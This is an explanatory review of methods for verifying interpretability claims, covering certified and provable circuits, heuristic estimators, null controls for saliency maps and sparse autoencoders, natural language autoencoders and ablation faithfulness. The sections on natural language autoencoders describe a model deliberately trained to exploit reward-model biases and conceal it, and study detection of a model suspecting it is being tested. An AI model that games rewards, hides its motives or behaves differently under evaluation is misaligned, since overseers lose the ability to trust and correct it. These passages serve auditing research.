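| Model's task | Components in network | Components in sampled circuit | Components in proved circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
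| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits were necessarily robust, because the search removes a component only after the verifier confirms that the circuit still agrees with the network. The ordinary search took less than a second on average, but it checked agreement on only three images at a time, so the comparison shows that three images are too few. An ordinary search that also tested many slightly altered copies of each image would make the comparison fairer, and might find circuits that are nearly as robust in much less time than the search with the verifier.

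The guarantee for the three classification models limits only how far the circuit's score for the correct class can differ from the network's. A circuit could meet this requirement and still choose another class if that class's score rose enough.

In the experiments on patching robustness, between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits from ordinary searches passed, depending on the model and the replacement values. Proved circuits for the CIFAR-10 model took about 90 minutes each and kept an average of 65.6 of its 72 components, and ordinary searches kept almost as many. Circuits that contain about nine-tenths of a network explain little about it, even if they match it closely.

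### How small is the smallest circuit, and how hard is it to find?

The third guarantee concerns size, because smaller circuits are easier to understand. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its six components are 1. Component 1 copies x₂, and components 2 and 3 both copy x₁. Components 4 and 5 are 1 when the inputs differ, and component 6 is always 0. The duplicates cancel out, so the network's output always equals x₂.

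The table uses their examples except in the first row, where the circuit they chose also meets the stricter standard in the second row:

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement, besides matching the network | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the match | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the match | 1, 2 and 3 |
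| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the match | 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching circuit has fewer components | 1 |

A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck on a circuit that is larger than necessary. Suppose a circuit has components 1, 2 and 3. Removing either 2 or 3 alone breaks the circuit's match with the model, but removing both leaves component 1, which matches perfectly. The deletion algorithm for abductive explanations never has this problem, because fixing an extra feature can't make an output less certain, whereas adding a component to a circuit can break the match.

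Hadad and colleagues prove that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added, provided three conditions hold. The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region must include the input region, and any mixture of component values taken from different inputs must itself be possible. One pass of the deletion algorithm then finds a subset-minimal circuit. The last condition is demanding because the values in one layer largely determine those in the next, so values taken from different inputs may never occur together.

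A "blocking set" is a group of components whose removal breaks the match. Under the same conditions, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one component from every blocking set. Abductive and contrastive explanations are related in the same way.

The cost of a search depends on how many times it has to check a candidate circuit. For a network with 72 components:

- A binary search, which Hadad and colleagues take from work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, needs about 7 checks but guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit. It removes progressively larger or smaller blocks of components to find a point where one more removal breaks the match.
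- A single pass of the deletion algorithm needs 72 checks.
- Repeating the pass until nothing more can go needs up to 2,628 checks and guarantees a locally minimal circuit.
- Trying every possible circuit to find the smallest would need about 4.7 × 10²¹ checks.

The blocking-set method avoids trying every circuit. It still includes an NP-complete problem, but solvers can often solve it in practice. Hadad and colleagues considered only blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the smallest circuit's size but doesn't always find the circuit itself.

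Each check is also hard, because exact verification is NP-hard for networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Hadad and colleagues limited the verifier to 45 seconds of case-splitting per question. When they tested the ordinary circuits for input robustness, the verifier left 1 to 5 per cent of cases undecided, and they excluded these from the percentages. Because verification takes most of the computation, they expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve.

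### Certifying a circuit against changes in the data

The examples a researcher uses to find a circuit are another source of error. To find an image model's circuit for crocodiles, for instance, a researcher gives a search algorithm a set of crocodile photographs, known as a concept dataset. Swapping a few photographs for equally good ones can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) proposes a way to identify the components that would stay in the circuit despite such changes. The method works with any search algorithm.

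By default, the procedure for images makes 1,000 smaller datasets by deleting each photograph with a probability of 60 per cent. It runs the search on each dataset and counts how often each component is selected. The final circuit contains only components selected more than 95 per cent of the time, after an allowance for sampling error that gives 99.9 per cent confidence. The procedure certifies components selected less than 5 per cent of the time as outside the circuit. It also leaves out the remaining components, but certifies nothing about them.

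The guarantee comes from the random deletion. If someone adds one photograph to the dataset, random deletion removes it 60 per cent of the time, leaving a random selection from the original dataset. The addition can therefore change a component's selection rate by at most 40 percentage points. A rate above 95 per cent will stay above 55 per cent, so most of the smaller datasets will still lead to the same decision. If someone adds two photographs, random deletion removes both only 36 per cent of the time. The rate could then fall to 31 per cent, so the guarantee fails.

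In general, let p be the probability of deletion and τ the required selection rate. The number of changes covered is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

where a change can add, remove or replace one example. The default settings give r = 1. Raising p to 0.99 gives r = 59, but then each smaller dataset contains only about ten of every thousand examples, and the search may have too little to work with.

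Anani and colleagues state the guarantee more strongly than this argument allows. Their theorem says that a certified component keeps its status after any r changes, and they describe the whole circuit as provably unchanged. But a selection rate that stays above 50 per cent may still fall below the 95 per cent threshold. For example, the search might select a component unless one particular photograph is present. If the original dataset lacks that photograph, the component's rate is 100 per cent. If adding the photograph lowers the rate to 60 per cent, the procedure would drop the component from the circuit. A component with a rate of 94 per cent could also rise above the threshold and enter the circuit. The certificate supports a weaker claim, that after r changes the search would still select each certified component more often than not.

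Even the weaker claim is useful, and because the procedure reuses calculations, it takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single run of the search. Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-2 Small. One task required the model to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The certified circuit used 12.9 per cent of the model's connections, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary circuit, and both chose the right name every time.

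The results on images are harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the image model ResNet-101 classified 7 per cent correctly, while its certified circuits classified 94 per cent correctly. Anani and colleagues take such gains as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would have scored 100 per cent. A circuit also can't explain why the model misclassified an image if the circuit classifies it correctly.

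Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete or definitive account of the model, because the guarantee applies only to a given concept dataset and a given kind of change. Certification also doesn't involve comparing the circuit with the network, so a search that always returned the same components would pass, like the SAE that always outputs the same features.

### Estimating without a proof

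Mathematicians can often estimate a quantity well without being able to prove much about it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes turning this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. The proposal starts by assuming that two events are independent unless there is a reason to think they are related, so it estimates the probability of both by multiplying their separate probabilities. Anyone can later overturn the estimate by pointing out a relationship between the events.

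One of their examples concerns twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range has about a 7.85 per cent chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true about 0.62 per cent of the time, and there would be about 6,160 pairs of twin primes in that range.

A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 12,320. If x is a prime above 3, x + 2 has a 1/2 chance of avoiding a factor of 3, compared with 2/3 for a random number, which lowers the estimate to about 9,240. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to about 8,140, compared with the true number of 8,169.

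The default rule can also fail completely. It gives the same first estimate of 6,160 for pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. A valid argument can also make an estimate worse. In the twin prime example, the observation about odd numbers moved the estimate from about 2,000 too low to more than 4,000 too high. Christiano and colleagues think no estimator can avoid this entirely.

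They call the algorithm they are looking for a heuristic estimator. It would take a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. They propose six conditions:

- It estimates a known constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- If one of the arguments is a proof that the quantity is at least zero, it never returns a negative estimate.
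- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change its estimate.
- It multiplies its estimates for two quantities if no argument gives a reason to think they are related.

When they published the list, they knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Two of the conditions were also imprecise, because it is unclear how to define "irrelevant" and "related".

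*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, an estimator might be asked for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no other information, it should expect each digit to average 4.5 and estimate 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits should bring it to the true value of 78. If the estimator could have predicted that the proofs would lower its estimate, it should have started lower.

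Satisfying this condition may take a lot of computation. The researchers studied one version of it for a standard statistics problem, estimating the average product of several related normal variables. They showed that computing a linear estimator that meets it is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a large logic puzzle. Approximate versions may be easier.

### Estimates for neural networks

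According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Random testing is poorly suited to this because even a large sample can easily miss a rare failure.

Some researchers try to calculate a model's average behaviour from its parameters, without running it on any inputs. This is easy for a single ReLU unit. If its input follows the standard normal distribution, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate made by averaging 10,000 random runs would typically be off by about 0.006.

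In a network with several layers, the inputs to later units are related to each other and not exactly normally distributed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that describes these inputs with quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are averages, the second are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. The algorithm updates the cumulants layer by layer and ignores those above a chosen order. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes more computation.

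Wu and colleagues tested the method on multilayer perceptrons with random parameters and four hidden layers of 256 units each. With the same amount of computation, it estimated the average output more accurately than random sampling did, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This advantage held for amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and was larger for estimates of the probability of a rare output.

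They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough precision, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem assumes that each unit applies a polynomial function, so it doesn't cover the ReLU networks in the experiments. It also bounds only the average error over networks with random parameters, so for any particular network the method gives an estimate without a guarantee.

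Trained networks are a much harder case, because training creates relationships between parameters that random networks lack, and an estimator that doesn't account for them may be badly wrong. Wu and colleagues assume normally distributed inputs, which simplifies the calculations, but language models take human text as input, and nobody has a formula for its distribution. The method's advantage over sampling also shrinks as networks get deeper.

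The Alignment Research Center hopes that these difficulties are temporary. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on its work, describes its conjecture that a method that exploits a model's structure can always estimate a quantity at least as well as random sampling can. To test such ideas, its researchers released a set of tiny trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. *AlgZoo*, the post that introduced them, presents them as difficult test cases despite their size.

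The Alignment Research Center treats explaining a trained model as estimating its loss, the measure of error that training minimised, from the model's mechanism. 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, a summary of the release, reports that the largest model the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. In an August 2026 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) set the target of matching the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. He described this as surprisingly difficult even for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

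### The distance to frontier models

Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K2, an openly released language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. The table compares it with the largest model in each approach's main experiments. Except for GPT-2 Small's, the parameter counts follow from the sizes of the models' layers.

| Approach | Largest model | Parameters | How many times larger Kimi K2 is |
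|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | Transformer that finds the largest of four numbers | 8,300 | 120 million |
| Provable circuit discovery | Traffic sign classifier | 270,000 | 3.7 million |
| Certified Circuits | GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 8,000 |
| Heuristic estimators | Multilayer perceptron with random parameters | 330,000 | 3 million |

Certified Circuits has scaled furthest because it proves the least about the network. It treats the search algorithm as a black box and only counts which components the algorithm selects, so its computing time depends on how long the search takes. The other approaches have to follow the network's calculations, and how hard that is depends on more than the number of parameters. The traffic sign classifier has over 30 times as many parameters as the transformer that finds the largest number, but its guarantees cover only inputs close to a few images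 at a time, while a compact proof for the transformer covers every possible input. For a language model, the number of possible inputs is also an obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are more than 6 × 10¹⁸ different texts of four fragments.

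## Do heuristic methods pass tests that they could fail?

Proofs about internal mechanisms cover only small networks or narrow properties, so for most models researchers have to support an explanation with tests. A test provides little evidence unless a wrong explanation would probably fail it. Researchers can check this with a null control, which applies the method where there is nothing to find, such as to a network with random parameters.

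Suppose half of the networks an auditor examines contain a certain mechanism, and a method reports it in 95 per cent of those. If the method also reports the mechanism in 90 per cent of the networks that lack it, a positive report raises the probability that the mechanism is present from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. If that false positive rate is 5 per cent instead, the probability rises to 95 per cent. An auditor who tests the method only on networks with the mechanism can't distinguish these two cases, because the method detects it equally often in both.

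### Saliency maps of randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to image models. They replaced a trained model's parameters with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. In one version they randomised more and more layers, from the output back to the input, and in another they randomised only a single layer.

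They also trained models on images with shuffled labels. These models memorised their training images, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on them, but a model trained this way does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same map for this model as for a properly trained one, the map can't be explaining how images relate to their labels.

The methods responded very differently to random parameters:

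| Method | How it computes the map | Effect of randomising the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how fast the output changes with each pixel | The map changes |
| GradCAM | Uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, so it highlights regions | The map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network | Almost none |
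| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps | Almost none |
| Integrated gradients | Accumulates gradients between a baseline and the image | The outline survives, but the signs change |

The Guided Backpropagation maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in an image without using a model. The crisp outline of a bird in such a map comes from the photograph, though a viewer may take it as evidence that the model has recognised the bird.

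Integrated gradients preserves outlines because its formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero whatever the parameters are, so a white digit on a black background shows up even in the map of a random network. The signs of the scores depend on the parameters, and the ranking of the signed scores became unrelated to the original almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layers, although the map still looked much the same.

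Later work partly confirmed these results and partly disputed the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random parameters. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome depends on the images. It used images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one model trained to identify the shape and another the digit. On these images, Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the object that determined the label and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A photograph with one prominent object is harder to judge, because a good map of a trained model and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight that object.

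Researchers still use the test, and sometimes read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its own method's maps changed when the parameters did, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But a method that scored pixels at random, using the parameters as the random seed, would also pass. The test can expose a method that ignores the model on a given kind of image, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the parameters in some way.

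### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that appeared to respond. The analysis had tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests, so some looked significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It collects reports that feature attribution, circuit discovery, SAEs and probes (simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations) have produced plausible explanations for random networks. Even methods that match a network's internal states to an algorithm can succeed on a random network.

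Its own demonstration uses BERT, a 2018 language model, with random parameters. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations, but it would not remove a probe's better-than-chance accuracy in classifying the reviews.

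The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. They would then test the result against alternatives chosen in advance. The simplest procedure scores the explanation of the trained network, runs the same method on B randomised networks, and calculates

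p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, just below the usual 5 per cent threshold. That threshold limits false alarms for a single test only, so a researcher who tests every layer still has to correct for the number of layers.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the procedure to three probes, with 100 randomised networks for each:

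| Property that the probe reads | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Where a named place is | Pythia-160m | Every layer is better | The final layers are better |

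The first result is consistent with BERT containing information about sentiment. A review that contains the word "terrible" is probably negative, and traces of the word survive a pass through random layers. The probe can detect those traces in either network, so its success isn't evidence that BERT's training did anything to represent sentiment.

The choice of which parts of a model to randomise also affects what a comparison shows. For the place names, the researchers kept Pythia's trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word fragment at the input, and randomised the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent. The comparison therefore isolates what training the later layers contributes. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested the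 effect of all the training. Researchers could also use partly trained versions of the model or models trained on shuffled labels for comparison.

*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. It also acknowledges that comparison with a random network is a weak test. A trained network may differ from a random one for reasons unrelated to the proposed explanation, and several incompatible explanations may all pass.

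### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

SAEs are an obvious candidate for a null control because researchers judge them by indirect measures. *The Dead Salmons* cites a study in which SAEs found apparently interpretable features in random transformers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead.

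They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these features. They then trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

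When all the features were equally common, one type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although each reconstructed about two-thirds of the variation in the activations. One of these, BatchTopK, found three of the 3,200 features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, every type reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent.

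The SAEs recovered mostly the common features. Under the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature activity, and the most common 43 per cent for about 99 per cent. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features. This matters a great deal to an auditor looking for a rare but dangerous concept, though it may not matter to someone who wants a rough summary of typical text.

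Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. An SAE has an encoder, which determines which features are active, and a decoder, which stores a direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active features. One baseline fixed the encoder at random values, and another did the same with the decoder. A third, the soft-frozen decoder, let the decoder learn but kept each direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the standard measures detect real features, ordinary SAEs should easily outscore all three baselines.

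These are the headline scores, mainly for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

| Measure | What it tests | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How much of the variation in the activations the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a feature's label which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | Whether a single feature can identify a concept, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
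| Causal editing | Whether swapping features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing scores 0.5 on interpretability and sparse probing. In a typical editing task, researchers transfer feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model's output puts Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

The comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it looks in the table, because the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen decoder, which is far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature learned in training, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because they suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay near their random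 starting points. If they are right, the result is evidence about how SAEs learn, but it doesn't show that random features do as well as learned ones.

The fully frozen versions are closer to a true null control, and they scored clearly lower than ordinary SAEs on two of the measures. Their reconstruction scores were 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.85, and their causal editing scores were between 0.57 and 0.63, against 0.72 to 0.74. Sparse probing barely distinguished them from ordinary SAEs. In one setting the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the ordinary SAE, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. The test picks the best feature for each concept from a dictionary of 73,728, and with so many features, some will match the concept by chance. Even these baselines had one of their two parts trained, so their scores show what an SAE can achieve without learning the other.

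Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Developers have continued to use SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary findings published in June, introduces a new variant and calls SAEs "a valuable tool", though it was not written as a reply to the study.

SAEs are still useful only when their results are checked against something other than their own scores. If swapping a feature changes a model's answer as predicted, the edit works, whether or not the feature is one of the model's natural units. An SAE can also suggest hypotheses for later tests. High scores for reconstruction and interpretability don't justify treating the dictionary as an inventory of the model's concepts, particularly since SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features.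 The absence of a feature for a concept also doesn't show that the model lacks that concept.

### How developers tested natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders raise the same problem, but it is easier to overlook because their output is already in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train copies of a model in pairs. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. The other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the verbaliser's text and stops at the layer that the activation came from.

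The verbaliser wrote nonsense before it was trained for the task. The developers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. This warm start alone let the pair recover 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations. A penalty during later training keeps the verbaliser close to its initial writing style. In some early runs without a warm start, the texts became gibberish even as the reconstruction improved, so the reward for close reconstruction doesn't require the text to be readable or true.

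The developers checked the method in several other ways:

- They tested whether the texts contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task they rose from 83 to 86 per cent.
- They looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction suffered little, which suggests that it relies on the ordinary meaning of the words.
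- They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a prompt that rewarded even numbers and then asked it for an odd one. It usually gave an even number. They edited the text to say that even numbers were penalised and used the difference to alter the activations, which made odd answers more common. A random change of activations had less effect. The original behaviour was brittle, however, and appeared not to replicate through the public version of the model.
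- They investigated why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The texts suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The developers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

They also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. They sampled 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the text for any point mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 2 of the 50 ordinary coding sessions used as a control. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its answers. With only 50 control transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent, so a rate just above 5 per cent is weak evidence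 that the model suspected a test.

A random network is hard to use as a null control for a natural language autoencoder, because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the network and a random copy can't write English. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a useful substitute, which replaces the warm-start summaries with deliberately false ones. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the autoencoder trained this way recovered 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for a normal one, but 99.3 per cent of its claims about the input were implausible.

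The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain much of the result. Another version, trained only on the part of the summaries about the end of the passage, recovered 67 per cent. The training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand soon disappeared, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

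The normal version also did poorly, with only 7.6 per cent of its claims judged plausible. For Opus 4.6, the post gives 64 per cent for claims about themes and 24 per cent for claims about details. The experiment covers one small model and uses another language model as the judge, so these rates may not apply elsewhere. But it does show that text can get a high reconstruction score even when almost all of it is false.

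### Models with a planted mechanism

A null control measures how often a method finds something that isn't there. To test whether the method misses real mechanisms, researchers can plant one and see if the method recovers it. For example, they could write the two checks of network B by hand and test whether a circuit search finds both. The artificial data for SAEs worked this way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a more realistic case, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious scientific paper. The paper described 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then asked an AI agent to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour.

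Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. When the agents could search all of the model's training data, the natural language autoencoder raised their success rate. When they could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the documents about the biases, ordinary search worked well and the natural language autoencoder gave no benefit.

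This is better evidence than a reconstruction score, since the agents could have failed. But several features of the test made success easier than it would be in practice:

- The developers applied the autoencoder at a layer where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. A version trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models. Someone auditing an ordinary model would not know where to look.
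- The verbaliser began as a copy of the planted model, which had learned about the fictitious paper. Its texts may therefore draw on its own memory of the paper as well as on the activation.
- The developers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They had reasons for this, but the change favours the kind of evidence that the autoencoder supplies.
- Documents had described the hidden motive in plain English. A motive that emerged by itself during training might have no such description, which could make it harder to put into words.

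The artificial data for SAEs had a different limitation. Its features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in real models. Success on such a simple task may not carry over to real models, so failure is more informative. A planted test also needs a null control. Auditing an otherwise identical model without the hidden motive would show how often agents report one that doesn't exist.

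### Can the check refute the explanation?

Šekrst and Geld argue that the developers' advice to confirm the texts by other methods fails in the case that matters most, when a commercial model is suspected of deception. Researchers then have no known answer to compare with, as they do when they have planted a hidden motive in a model themselves.

Their argument depends on distinguishing the part of a text that identifies a state from the part that describes what the state does. In the statement that a state "fires on words like 'sorry'" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news", the first part may be enough for the reconstructor. Replacing the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as far as the new words change the reconstructed activation. The developers' experiment with deleted claims covered only claims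 about the input, so it doesn't settle the question.

Šekrst and Geld therefore require an independent check that could refute the explanation and that the verbaliser couldn't have adapted to during training. Reconstruction doesn't qualify, because the two copies are trained together. Paraphrasing can rule out a hidden code but can't reveal a false claim. The search for faulty training data comes closest, because the developers might have found none.

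The evidence on test awareness is weaker by this standard. Making prompts more realistic tended to reduce the number of texts that mentioned a test, as expected if the model had become less suspicious. But the same drop would occur if the model's internal state only registered artificial wording or benchmark formatting. A better test would include prompts that look artificial but give the model good reason to believe they are real.

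Šekrst and Geld suggest a quick way to check individual claims. The researcher edits the part of a text that describes what a state does and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If both produce the same activation, the score never supported the claim. If the activations differ, the researcher adds the difference to the model's activations and checks whether the behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Developers can do this with any model whose internals they can access, including a commercial one, so the lack of known correct answers is less of an obstacle than Šekrst and Geld imply.

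Passing this check would still leave some doubt. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that, in the experiment with even numbers, the altered activations carried the content of the edit. The model may have reacted as it would to a prompt that said even numbers were penalised, whatever the original state represented. The check can refute a claim that predicts the wrong behaviour, but it may not distinguish a belief about rewards from a stored copy of the instructions. For exploratory work, Šekrst and Geld accept untested claims if researchers label them as hypotheses and report how often the verbaliser's checkable claims are false. For audits, they want each claim about what a state does to pass an intervention test before it is recorded.

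## Do ablation tests show that a circuit is right?

The standard test of a proposed circuit is to ablate the rest of the model and compare the output with that of the whole model. If the two outputs are close, researchers call the circuit faithful. However, the faithfulness score depends heavily on what replaces the ablated activity, and a circuit can score well while leaving out components that the model uses.

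### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example uses the sentences about Mary and John on which Anani and colleagues tested their certified circuits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 Small completes these sentences with the right name, "Mary", and proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that John's name appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output.

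A language model gives every possible next word a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's, and the difference averaged 3.56 for the full model. They then replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with three different names, none of them repeated. The average logit difference was then 0.46 lower, or 87 per cent of the full model's.

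That figure covers only the attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the model's multilayer perceptrons running when they measured it. When they disabled those in every layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

Wang and colleagues also found that the model has backup heads. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. As with network B, you can't tell from a faithfulness score whether a circuit includes these backups, so they devised the completeness test described earlier, which removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model.

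The 26-head circuit passed this test when the researchers removed heads at random or one functional group at a time, but failed when they searched for the most damaging set to remove, adding one head at a time. For some sets, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, they found a situation where removing it changed the result by at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

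Faithfulness establishes little by itself, as a simpler circuit shows. This circuit omitted the backup heads and the "negative" name movers, which lower the right name's logit. Its average was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, although it leaves out more of what the model does.

### Choices that change the score

An analyst who runs an ablation test has to make several choices that the circuit itself doesn't settle. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same ones. These are the main choices:

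| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Replacement values | Zeros, an average over other inputs, or the activity from one other input (resampling) |
| What to replace | A component's whole output (a node), or only what it sends to one other component (an edge) |
| Where in the text | Every word position, or only the positions that the circuit doesn't specify |
| Direction | Damage a run on a normal input, or repair a run on an altered one |
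| Metric | Logit difference, accuracy, or the distance between output probabilities |

Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit using different combinations of ablation choices. Replacing edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than using averages, and ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only at specific positions. Some combinations scored above 100 per cent and others below zero, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. The combination of edges and specific positions is closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, and its median score was well over 100 per cent.

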